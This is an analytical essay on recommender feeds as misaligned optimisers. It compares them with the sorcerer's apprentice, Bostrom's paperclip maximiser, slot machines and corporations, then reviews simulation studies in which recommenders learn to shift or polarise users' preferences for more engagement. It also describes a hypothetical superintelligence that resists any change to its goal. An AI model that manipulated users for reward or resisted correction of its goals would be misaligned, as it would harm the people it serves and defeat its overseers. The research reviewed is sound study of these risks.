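YouTube's years of counting views are a good example of the incomplete order in the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice. The company asked for views and got them, along with misleading thumbnails. But the apprentice doesn't know the charm that stops the broom, while YouTube could step in, and did so in 2012 by changing the measure. Facebook could step in too, but it weakened its "bad for the world" filter to keep up visits. The fable doesn't cover that case, because the apprentice gains nothing from the extra water and wants the broom to stop.

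The stories also differ from feeds in who gets hurt. The apprentice and the bottle-maker suffer from their own orders, whereas a feed's users suffer from orders they didn't give. "The Monkey's Paw" comes closer, since the wish kills someone who did not make it, but the father would never have accepted the money in exchange for that death.

A medical comparison in the same article describes platforms better. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, yet he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener argued that the power to correct a machine is likewise useless without information about when to use it. Companies that run feeds can change any weight, but they know far more about what people clicked than about what people thought of it afterwards, so they may not find out that a correction is due.

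Wiener expected the danger to grow as machines became faster and better at learning, because people would understand what a machine had done only after it had finished. He considered a machine that learned to wage war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, quotes this passage for its overlap with later discussions of AI risk.

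### A machine that makes paperclips

The best-known of those later discussions replaces the magic with a superintelligent machine. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The first of two passages about paperclips illustrates that such a machine need not share human motives. Its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the second passage, a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine starts turning first the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

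To produce this result, a machine with a strange goal must also be able to plan well enough to overcome opposition, and it must have a reason to protect its goal. Bostrom argues that a rational agent has such a reason. If an agent whose top goal is X changed itself to want Y, it would stop working towards X, and X would become less likely. The agent judges the change by its current goal, so it will not make it. He limits the argument to minds with one clearly identified top goal, which he thinks humans may not have.

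A ranking formula has no plans, so it doesn't resist when its goal is changed. When Facebook reduced the weight of "angry" reactions, any resistance came from people. A feed also has no single top goal, because its score is the sum of many terms.

The paperclip story captures how harm can occur without malice. A formula that adds up predicted reactions gives no weight to a user's sleep or marriage unless somebody adds a term for them, just as the paperclip machine uses up the planet without any hostility toward the people on it. The formula also sets no limit on how much a user should watch. But the analogy fails in one respect, because users can cancel their accounts, while the people in the story are not the machine's customers and have no such option.

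Bostrom's paperclip example was about superintelligence, whose ethical issues he called "quite distinct" from those in "current automation and information systems". Critics who call a video site a paperclip maximiser therefore use his conclusion without the premises that led to it. The usual complaint about feeds is closer to another passage in the same paper, where he suggests that a superintelligence might bring about a "false utopia", a state that people would now judge desirable but in which they have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. Without the irreversibility, that could describe an app that gives people what they ask for and leaves them worse off.

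### The slot machine in a pocket

In May 2016 Tristan Harris, who had worked on design ethics at Google, published an essay called "How Technology Hijacks People's Minds". According to Fortune (2016), the essay charged that products from Facebook to Gmail and Netflix manipulate people to raise engagement, exploiting their need for approval, their sense of social obligation and their weakness for the kind of rewards that slot machines give. *The Binge Breaker*, a profile of Harris, quotes him calling his iPhone "a slot machine in my pocket". A slot machine pays out unpredictably, so any pull might win. Checking a phone can work the same way, since it may turn up a message from a friend or nothing.

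The slot machine comparison draws on a study of real gambling, Natasha Dow Schüll's *Addiction by Design: Machine Gambling in Las Vegas* (2012). Harris and Raskin interviewed her in *What Happened in Vegas*, an episode of their podcast. They say she spent years studying how slot machines hold gamblers in "an endless loop of play", without imagining that similar designs would reappear on smartphones. If the loop is what holds people, a feed can resemble a slot machine without offering jackpots, because an endless list of videos removes the natural points at which a person might stop.

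Unlike a slot machine, which gives every player the same odds, a feed learns each user's tastes. TikTok picks videos for each person using records of what held their attention before. This could make a feed harder to put down than a slot machine. It also makes a feed more useful, since the same learning can find good lessons for someone who wants to draw.

Gambling losses are also easier to count than the losses from watching videos. On a hypothetical machine that returns 90% of the money staked, a player who bets £1 ten times a minute makes 600 bets an hour and loses about £60. She can read the loss off the screen, and few people would dispute that it is a loss. An hour of videos might include a repair tip that saves her £100 and a quarrel that spoils her evening, with no balance on the screen to show whether she gained or lost overall.

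Critics object most to the suggestion that users are helpless. According to Stanford's summary of Harris's 2017 talk *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, human brains are "no match for" the engineers, designers and companies competing for attention. Fortune's writer found the essay's case compelling and asked how else to explain the average of 50 minutes a day that Facebook said users spent on its site and messaging app. Users may have enjoyed that time. The average household spent far longer watching television, and neither figure shows whether people watched or scrolled from compulsion or for pleasure.

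Facebook's internal records are also evidence against the claim that users in general are helpless, since a company whose users couldn't leave would not have worried so much about losing visits. The records describe large groups, so they don't rule out compulsion in a minority of users.

InsideHook's *Former Google Product Philosopher Thinks Technology Is Purposely Addictive* (2016) reports that half of American teenagers thought they were addicted to their smartphones. That figure reflects how teenagers describe themselves, not a diagnosis. The article also reports Harris's view that people who think self-control is enough forget the thousand people at work on the other side of the screen. He is right that the contest is unequal, but most people could still manage it, and only measurements of self-control can show how many do not. That number has mattered more since the word "addictive"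 began to appear in laws as well as magazine profiles.

Some heavy use may not be a problem for the user. A reader's review of Schüll's book, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, opens with a video sponsored by TikTok that told the reviewer to stop scrolling and go outside. This puzzled the reviewer, who had wanted to spend hours on dance routines and drawing tutorials with "no intention of copying" them. The reviewer considers whether TikTok is being a good corporate citizen, and looks to Schüll's work on gambling for another explanation. The reviewer wanted those hours but may or may not have endorsed them on reflection, and a comparison with gambling tends to assume they would not have.

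The Facebook employee's comparison with fast food is more modest. It doesn't require compulsion, only a pleasure now that is outweighed by later harm, so it fits the gap between what people choose in the moment and what they would choose on reflection. But it leaves out personalisation, since a burger restaurant has the same menu for everybody. Its customers can also usually see what they are ordering.

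### The corporation as a slow AI

In December 2017 two science fiction writers argued that corporations were already something like Bostrom's machine. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, begins with an example from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, in which an AI told to pick strawberries destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine could solve problems beyond any human and yet never do what most adults have done, step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. He calls this ability insight, and thinks that corporations lack it. He concedes that the people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but objects that capitalism does not reward them for using it.

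Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a talk he gave in Leipzig in December 2017, calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". They are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they pursue goals. They replace their staff much as a body replaces its cells, and can dispense even with a chief executive. A company may exist to make cars or beer, but it needs revenue to survive, so revenue is the paperclip that all companies share. Stross reached the comparison independently of Chiang's essay, which he came across halfway through writing the talk. Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) reported the talk within days, and its writer said he shared the view.

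Stross applies the idea to attention. A week has only 168 hours in which anyone can look at advertisements, and most advertisements are irrelevant to most people, so the industry needs to learn who each person is and what interests them. Facebook and Twitter then adjust what they show to keep people's attention. He adds that the content need not be pleasant, because people also reflexively pay attention to threats and horrors, as when drivers slow down to look at an accident.

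The comparison explains why an owner would keep a harmful objective after learning of the harm, which the broom and the paperclip machine do not. If the machine is the whole company, including its software and staff, then it was working normally when Facebook decided to weaken its filter. The comparison also allows for the objection that only the company has a goal and the feed is its instrument. Stross and Chiang can accept that objection and direct their criticism at the company.

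A paperclip maximiser has a single goal by definition, but companies have several. Stross admits this, listing a company's stated purpose, its profits, its expansion into new areas and the desires of whoever is in charge. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that corporations were not superintelligences, because they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and do many things worse than a single person. Facebook's staff, who hesitated over how much weight to give an emoji, resemble a loosely integrated group more than a single-minded machine. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025) still uses the simpler analogy, presenting companies as pursuing profit with "ruthless, blind efficiency".

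Regulation can also change how a company behaves. Stross gives the example of cars, which had no standard seat belts in the 1950s and no crumple zones in the 1970s, until regulation made them safer. He thinks this check fails in two ways. Regulators need people who understand an industry, so they recruit from it, and the recruits may go on serving it. Laws also arrive late. The European Union's rule on cookie notices took effect in 2011, when websites already had many ways to track visitors without cookies. Stross expects the harm to grow as software speeds up, because governments built their controls for slow companies.

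He ends by imagining an app that trains its users in mob violence against people its developer hates. He concludes that the developer would be just another paperclip maximiser, "and you are the paper". An early commenter asked what corporation would want its users to attack people. This is a good objection, because seeking revenue doesn't give a company a reason to hate anyone.

Chiang instead believes the likeness explains why technology executives fear a ruthless machine: they recognise their own attitude to business in it. He thinks their fear is probably sincere but is no sign of a real threat. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts the likeness in his reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He classes companies and future AI systems as "non-human optimizers", along with evolution, which favours reproduction, and politics, which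 favours winning elections. He argues that Facebook's employees know people value their offline relationships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

Alexander objects to treating a resemblance as evidence. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he writes, but nobody concludes from this that people will never build one. He also disputes the history, saying that the theory of AI risk came from Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took an interest later. Several readers of Slate Star Codex answered that Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only as a way to discuss it. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang also dismisses the threat, so Alexander did have a claim to rebut. Another commenter thought that singling out corporations took motivated reasoning.

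Alexander's rule applies in the other direction too. If a company's resemblance to a paperclip maximiser cannot rule out such a machine ever existing, a feed's resemblance to one cannot show that it will exist. To learn about catastrophe from feeds, someone would have to identify a mechanism that both cases share and show that it still operates on the larger scale.

### The faulty GPS

Williams (2018), in *The Faulty GPS*, a chapter of his book *Stand Out of Our Light*, argues that information technology ought to work as a GPS for people's lives. He recalls realising, while working at Google, that he had more technology in his life than ever and found it harder than ever to do the things he wanted to do. People set themselves goals such as learning the piano, spending more time with their family or planning a trip, but the dashboards in product meetings showed other goals, such as views,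 clicks and time on the site.

He then asks the reader to imagine a GPS with aims of its own. On the first trip, the new device guides its owner efficiently to the right place. The second trip ends several streets from the intended address, and she blames a random glitch or an old map. The third ends miles away, on the opposite side of town from her destination. The errors mount until she gives up and enters her home address, and the device gives her a route that would take hours and end in a different city. Williams writes that any reasonable person would take it back to the store or throw it out of the car window.

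He asks what reasons anyone could have for keeping a device that they knew would take them somewhere else. Nobody would accept this from a product that directs them through physical space, he argues, yet people accept it every day from products that direct them through information. He gives no firm answer, but at the end of the chapter he wonders whether the designers of digital products have failed to allow for what the novelist Aldous Huxley called people's "almost infinite appetite for distractions".

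There are more ordinary reasons. The driver typed in an address, so she can compare it with the place where she ends up:

error = distance between the address entered and the place of arrival

A driver gives a GPS a destination, but someone who opens a feed while waiting in a queue usually hasn't specified a goal, and often doesn't have one in mind. The company can measure how far the visit fell short of its own target, such as ten minutes of viewing, but it has no data on what the user wanted. Williams anticipates this, writing that when people don't know where they want to go, technology should help them work it out in the way they want. That standard is reasonable, but nobody can measure a failure to meet it as they would a GPS error, by the distance from the destination.

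The comparison works best when the user has a destination. Like Williams's driver, the tennis fan in YouTube's example had one, and she knew at once that she was in the wrong place.

The GPS analogy also fails because a feed sometimes shows people what they want to see. The same app may deliver a quarrel between strangers and the first photo of a cousin's baby. A feed is harder to replace, too, because someone who leaves a social network can't take her friends along, while a driver who buys another maker's GPS can still use the same roads.

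The word "faulty" is also misleading, because it suggests a malfunction. Williams himself says the system did what its makers intended. The numbers on the dashboards were the destinations he and his colleagues had been entering for millions of people. His story leaves out what the makers gained. A closer version might be a free GPS whose maker earns money from shopping centres along the road. It would get the driver home in 40 minutes instead of 25, by a route that passes the sponsors. She might not notice, because she has no other route to compare, and even if she did, she might keep the GPS because it was free. This version has the conflict of interest that Google's founders described in 1998.

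Interviewed for Sifted's *We must stop tech platforms from distracting us by design* (2019), Williams said that asking who was to blame was the wrong question. He thought the problem was structural and lay in misaligned incentives between the people who control a technology and the people who use it. He added that governments that control the media could have such incentives, as well as companies. He hoped users would not need to give up their devices, and asked for better metrics and business models. In his own analogy, he wants the makers to change the destinations and does not expect drivers to return the device.

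Williams's argument that nobody wakes up and asks how much time they can spend on social media today is weaker than the story. The claim is surely true of almost everyone, but nobody wakes up hoping to spend as long as possible at dinner with friends either, and a dinner that lasts until midnight has probably gone well. A measure such as time spent can be a fair sign that people are getting what they want, even if it isn't something they want in itself. A critic has to show that the measure diverges from users' interests.

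### The answers side by side

| | Who chose the goal? | Does the user know that the destination has changed? | Can the user leave? | Does the harm grow with capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | The company's staff | Often not, and many users had no destination | Yes, at some cost | Yes, where engagement and users' interests part |
| Enchanted broom | The apprentice, who is also the victim | Yes, as the water rises | Not until the master returns | Yes, because a faster broom is harder to stop |
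| Paperclip maximiser | Its programmers, by mistake | Perhaps, but too late | No | Yes, and without great capability there is no disaster |
| Slot machine | Its maker and the casino | The aim never changes, and players can know the odds | Yes, though some find it very hard | Better design may hold players longer, but the machine does not learn |
| Fast food | The seller | Customers can see what they order | Yes | Only if sellers make it harder to resist |
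| Corporation | Its owners and managers, under the need for revenue | Customers know that it seeks profit, but not always how | Customers often can, but other people it affects may not | Yes, if it outpaces regulation |
| Faulty GPS | The staff who entered other destinations | Yes, by the third trip | Yes, by returning it | The errors grow with use, for no stated reason |

The analogies about disasters differ from those about everyday troubles in whether people can leave. In the stories of the broom and the paperclips, nobody can get away and nobody present can switch the machine off, which matters at least as much as the mistaken goal. If the apprentice had known the charm for stopping the broom, the damage would have been limited to a wet floor. A feed can also have the wrong goal, but its users can close it and its owner can rewrite it.

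None of the everyday comparisons involves a product that learns from its user. A GPS that misleads a driver doesn't get better at it by collecting data on her driving, and it doesn't change her wish to get home. A feed has a record of what has held its user's attention, and it may also change what she wants.

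## Whether a recommender can learn to change its users, 2019–2022

*Human Compatible* (2019), a book about controlling AI by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, introduced many readers to the idea that a feed might learn to change what people want. Russell considered a system designed to maximize the probability that users click on what it shows them. He argued that changing the users works better than just showing them things they like to click on, because it is easier to choose items for people whose clicks are predictable, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He wrote that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to increase its reward, a passage that Ashton and Franklin (2022) took as the starting point for their own work on manipulation.

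Russell counted a resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He was more cautious about the evidence in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022). Asked whether algorithms were destroying society, he said "we actually don't know", because the companies keep the records of what users see and do. He still thought the algorithms had learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built".

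Few people doubt that what someone reads and watches can affect what they want. The disputed part of Russell's claim is that ranking software would find the changes in users' preferences that raise its score, and keep producing them because they raise it.

### Recommenders as an alignment problem

In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* urged the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, to take up the problem. They argued, independently of Russell's mechanism, that the big platforms optimise numbers only weakly correlated with what users care about, and that fixing this would be good practice for aligning more advanced AI. Both tasks require software that can learn values from ordinary language, make good use of scarce human judgments and withstand people who try to game it. Because recommenders already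 have billions of users, researchers would soon find out which ideas worked.

Vendrov and Nixon also estimated the direct harm. They put the time people spent on such platforms at 2.4 billion hours a day, equivalent to 100 million people using them around the clock. If better alignment would improve that time by 1%, the loss is a million years of healthy life every year. The 1% was a guess, and Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". The two also worried that better-aligned feeds might make people too trusting of more powerful systems, and that a tool for reducing anger could also be used to increase it.

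Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found their sources on harm unconvincing, and in October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative". Another reader, who worked on Netflix's recommender, was sure that people preferred its suggestions to random ones but did not know how to measure alignment beyond that.

### Why the planning horizon matters

Whether a recommender can increase its reward by changing its users depends on its planning horizon, which is how far ahead it counts rewards. In an invented example, a user visits a site ten times. Familiar content earns 0.6 units of engagement per session. Other content earns 0.4 in each of the first two sessions but shifts the user's taste, so it earns 0.8 in each of the remaining eight.

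| Total engagement after | Familiar content | Taste-shifting content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 session | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 sessions | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 sessions | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 sessions | 6.0 | 7.2 |

A system that maximises each session separately picks the familiar content, which scores 0.6 against 0.4 for the content that changes her. Over ten sessions, the content that changes her scores 7.2 against 6.0, so a system that maximises the ten-session total picks it instead. The totals are equal at four sessions.

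Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train software to pursue long-term reward. The program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that lead to more reward over a sequence of steps. Engineers set how much future rewards count with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the program multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. At 0 only the present session counts, and at 1 every session counts equally. In the invented case, the taste-shifting content yields more total discounted reward once the factor exceeds about 0.72.

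The example assumes that the user's taste can shift and that the shift increases total engagement. If her engagement rose only to 0.6 after the first two sessions, the total would be 5.6, and shifting her taste would bring no gain even over the longest horizon.

Many recommenders have a short horizon. The ranking model that YouTube described in 2016, for example, estimated viewing time one video at a time. A short horizon removes the reward for changing people, but *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that such systems can still cause systematic and unwanted changes in taste. A feed that shows a football fan only football may narrow his interests, whether or not the system is rewarded for that.

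### Incentives that an outer loop can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a short horizon reliably keeps a program from learning to change its users. A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users "hidden" if the program would not learn to act on it even with ample training, for instance because the training never credits an action with its later effects.

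In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A program that learns only from the current round should therefore always defect, and ordinary short-sighted programs did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains a group of programs side by side, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and randomly varies their settings. Groups trained this way, especially large ones, often learned to cooperate. Each program still learned only from the current round, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score better when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

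A short horizon sometimes failed to prevent cooperation even without the outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, on the same game with a discount factor of 0. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to be cooperating again when the good rewards from earlier cooperation arrived, and it attributed those rewards to the current move.

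Another experiment simulated a simple news site. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar articles, and readers who liked the top article came back more often while others drifted away. With the outer loop, the recommender's predictions improved faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, and typically ended up as a single type after a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which suggests that weak systems could not exploit their influence on readers.

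A site's average click rate can rise because less interested readers leave, even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose that a site has 50 readers who click on 20% of what they see and 50 who click on 60%, for an average of 40%. If 30 of the less interested readers leave, the average rises to about 49%. Someone who saw only the average might think that the recommender had improved or that readers' tastes had changed.

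As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that a program that changed its surroundings would not be there to benefit. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the toy news site.

### Polarising a simulated reader

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a program the long horizon that Russell had in mind. It made 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each time choosing an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users had different chances of clicking on each source. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the others. When the program showed partisan users an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their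 own. Kasirzadeh and Evans simplified this rule from research on social media that found exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

The program learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. It spent roughly the first quarter of the run identifying what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now keener on. It used the same strategy with right-wing users, but swapped the articles' politics. With the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, it mostly followed existing taste.

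The detour could bring more clicks overall. At the starting rate, the strong-left user would click on an average of 12 out of 30 left-wing articles. If the early articles raised this user's chance of clicking to 0.75, the maximum the researchers allowed, the last 15 recommendations alone would bring about 11 clicks.

Yet a much simpler program did about as well. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the run, then stuck to whichever source had drawn the most clicks per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced a polarising strategy when a largely harmless one would have earned a similar reward. The result also weakens the claim that manipulation is necessary for high engagement. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the random phase would have included some articles from the opposing side, which would have polarised users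 slightly by accident.

The two researchers acknowledge that their study shows what such a program can do, but reveals much less about how it would behave in practice. Their polarisation rule makes the program's task easier, because a handful of articles can move a user towards the extreme and nothing else in the user's life pulls the other way.

### Estimating a shift and penalising it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, proposed that companies should, before releasing a new recommender, predict how it would change its users. In the simulation, each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users with tastes around 80 and 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended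 to adopt the tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, a rule the researchers adapted from economics.

A recommender trained with a long horizon moved users away from their original tastes and towards similar ones. One trained with a short horizon did the same, but less strongly. Carroll and colleagues then trained penalised versions, which also received credit for recommending items that would have suited users' original tastes and the tastes users would have developed with a random feed. The figures below are total rewards per run, averaged over 1,000 runs.

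| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Of the four systems, the ordinary long-horizon one had the highest engagement, at 7.49, so a company that recorded only engagement would have called it the best. But the items it led users to choose were worth nothing overall when judged by users' original tastes.

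The penalised long-horizon system had the highest sum, as expected, since the researchers had trained it to maximise those three figures. Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight. Engagement was about 8% lower than with the ordinary short-horizon system, but about 30% lower than with the ordinary long-horizon one. A company already using a long-horizon system might well refuse to accept a drop that large.

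The researchers also showed that the method could work without direct access to users' tastes, which no company has. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, and used it in place of the users. A penalised system trained on this model scored 15.52 on the original simulated users, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one. The researchers had to assume they knew how tastes turn into choices. They also say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that it might not do so in real settings.

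### From simulations to working systems

All these experiments are simulations in which the researchers wrote the rules by which users change. The results therefore show what a learning program does when it can gain by changing people, but not how often it could gain this way on real feeds, or by how much. Changing a person's tastes may be slower and less reliable than finding another video she already wants to see.

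Some companies had begun to use reinforcement learning, the kind of training that Russell's argument requires. Kasirzadeh and Evans reported that Facebook was building it into its systems, and the company had tried it on notifications. Carroll and colleagues cited work led by YouTube and Meta, among others, and said that it had brought significant gains in practice. In the discussion of their essay, either Vendrov or Nixon wrote that such systems were a small but growing fraction of recommenders. A reader doubted that these systems planned at all, and thought that most reinforcement learning amounted to repeating what had worked before.

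The label also gives little information about how far ahead a system plans. A system may learn to plan across one evening's viewing but give no weight to a change of opinion that would raise its reward six months later. A notification system, which decides whether and when to interrupt someone, probably has fewer ways to change her tastes than a system that chooses what she watches.

Company experiments could have a similar effect without any reinforcement learning. An A/B test resembles the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied, because both keep the versions that score best. The length of the test acts as the horizon. In the ten-session example, the taste-shifting content would lose in a test that lasted two sessions. A ten-session test would show a gain of 20%, and staff could release that version without knowing why it had won. Platforms sometimes measure long-term effects, as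 Facebook did when it tracked the results of extra notifications for a year.

This is an inference from the design of such tests. Krueger and colleagues did not observe it in a company, and there are reasons to expect a weaker effect there. Population-based training can copy and compare programs many times in one run, while a company tests far fewer versions and its staff can reject one they dislike. Any gain from changing people would also compete with gains from matching recommendations to users better. Staff could reduce the risk by assigning versions to sessions instead of people, because if one version shifted a user's taste, the other versions shown to that user would benefit too. However, this design would also hide harm that builds up slowly.

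Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". An experiment showing that a feed changes people's opinions would support only part of Russell's claim, since the change could be a side effect. A fuller test would randomly assign people to a long-horizon or a short-horizon system and later have them choose from items that neither system had ranked. If the long-horizon group's choices had shifted towards the preferences that are easiest to satisfy, and the system had given up early clicks to shift them, that would be strong evidence for Russell's claim.

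### When a change of taste is manipulation

Suppose a woman who has never thought about pottery sees a video of a potter at work, watches several more and signs up for a class. The feed has changed what she wants, but few people would call this manipulation. Russell told the World Economic Forum that reading a newspaper also changes a person's preferences, and that people generally approve of what university or travel does to someone and disapprove of what a cult does. He said there is no good general account of the difference and asked moral philosophers for help.

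Asking users afterwards doesn't settle whether a recommender has worked against them, because people tend to approve of the views they now hold. In Russell's example, someone whom a feed has turned into a neo-fascist thinks he was deluded before. Appealing to his considered preferences doesn't settle the question either, since his earlier and later selves might both reflect carefully and reach opposite conclusions.

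Kasirzadeh and Evans judge a system by why it makes its recommendations. They compare it with what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two systems would make different recommendations in at least one situation, the real one is exploiting its influence, which they call user tampering. The pottery video passes if the other system would also have shown it because she seemed likely to enjoy it. Researchers can run this comparison in a simulation, but nobody can retrain a real feed on people it cannot influence. The criterion would also count some good teaching as tampering, such as a music app that assigns dull exercises first because pupils will then enjoy harder pieces.

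Carroll and colleagues judge the result instead. They define "safe shifts", changes they are willing to trust, and measure how far a recommender takes users away from them. One version compares users with their original tastes, which would flag the pottery class. The other allows for natural change. Ideally, the researchers would compare users with people who could see and weigh all the content for themselves, but no such people exist, so they use a random feed. This is a questionable substitute because a random feed also has a slant. If most of a site's videos are celebrity gossip, most of a random feed will be too, and the tastes that develop under it will count as natural. The researchers accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, and treat a large departure from it as a reason to investigate.

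Penalising a system for every change in its users could give it an incentive to keep them as they are. Krueger and colleagues would often prefer a system with no incentive either to change people or to keep them the same. Such a system might still change people incidentally, but it would gain nothing by stopping them from changing their minds in response to a good argument or new evidence.

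## Why more use can mean worse service: models from 2016 to 2026

A recommender can serve people badly without changing what they want. Someone may choose every video freely, regret the evening, and do the same the next night. A company that records only her choices will count both evenings as successes. Some people who build these products have good arguments for doubting that they are doing anything wrong.

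### The case that recommenders already serve their users

People use feeds voluntarily and keep returning to them. The Netflix engineer who replied to Vendrov and Nixon's essay considered people's preference for recommended titles over random ones a basic kind of alignment. The engineer also argued that because Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, it gains nothing from an extra hour that a customer regrets, and it loses her fee if she cancels. On this view, Netflix is misaligned with its customers only if they pay for something they don't want. This commercial argument does not apply to free products funded by advertising.

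A better recommender can also raise use by finding people things that suit them. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) models this for a service that suggests a popular hit when it cannot identify a viewer's own best title. Recommending a title makes people more likely to watch it. Suppose a viewer rates her best title at −1 and the hit at −4, where 0 means doing something else, and a recommendation adds 2. If the service recommends the hit, its score rises only to −2 and she watches nothing. If it recommends her best title, the score rises to 1 and she watches it. She is better off if the 2 points represent time saved on searching. If the recommendation merely drew her attention to the title, she has watched something she would have ranked below doing something else.

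A large field experiment supports the favourable reading. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov found that personalised rankings benefited consumers substantially more than a uniform list of bestsellers, though the benefits were uneven (cited in Uğurel and Yabe, 2026, *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*).

The engineer argued that alignment is hard to measure because customers say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. If a service followed their stated wishes and more of them cancelled, would that prove they had never really wanted to subscribe? Another reader was trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations after watching more than intended because of them. This reader suggested a minimal test, that a system is aligned if its users are better off because it exists.

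A company could apply that test only if it knew what people would have done without the suggestion. Uğurel and Yabe could find out because they simulated a varied population of travellers choosing restaurants, parks and concerts. The average traveller did better with a standard recommender than with none, so the system passed the test. Yet 39.7% of travellers had a worse outing than they would have chosen for themselves, while 43.8% had a better one. When the recommender withheld suggestions for outings that might not be worth the journey, the share who did worse fell to about 31%. The simulation doesn't measure how often real suggestions fail, but it does show that a recommender can help the average user while leaving many others worse off.

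### Two decision-makers in one user

The argument from free choice rests on the assumption that people choose what they want. Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen challenged this assumption in "Behaviorism is Not Enough" (2016) and called for "listening to users". Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan turned the criticism into a mathematical model in "The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" (2022). The platform in their model is run only to make its users happy, but it still goes wrong because it judges their happiness by what they do.

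Their example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, though she was hoping somebody would take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, a refill would probably have been welcome.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. They treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real preferences, a notion close to considered preferences. When an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user continues to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the risk of getting stuck there.

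Four quantities describe the situation:

- Value, v, is the average benefit of an item while the user still wants more.
- Span, q, is the probability after each item that she does still want more.
- Moreishness, p, is the probability that an item appeals to her impulsive side, so that she carries on regardless. The word describes food that is hard to stop eating.
- W is the benefit she would have got from spending the same time on something else.

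A visit has two phases. In the first, the user wants what she is watching. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each gives her v − W more than she would have had elsewhere. In the second, she has had enough but has not yet stopped. This lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W and gives her nothing. The averages for the whole visit are therefore

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

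user benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, she stays away and both figures are zero.

Suppose a site can show either cookery lessons or quarrels between strangers, with W set at 1. The lessons and quarrels have the same value and span, which isolates the effect of moreishness.

| | Cookery lessons | Quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Value (v) | 3 | 3 |
| Span (q) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
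| Moreishness (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Items the user wants | 5 | 5 |
| Further items she watches | 1 | 9 |
| Session length | 6 | 14 |
| User benefit | 5 × 2 − 1 = 9 | 5 × 2 − 9 = 1 |

She spends more than twice as long on the quarrels and gets a ninth of the benefit. A site that measured satisfaction by session length would show her the quarrels.

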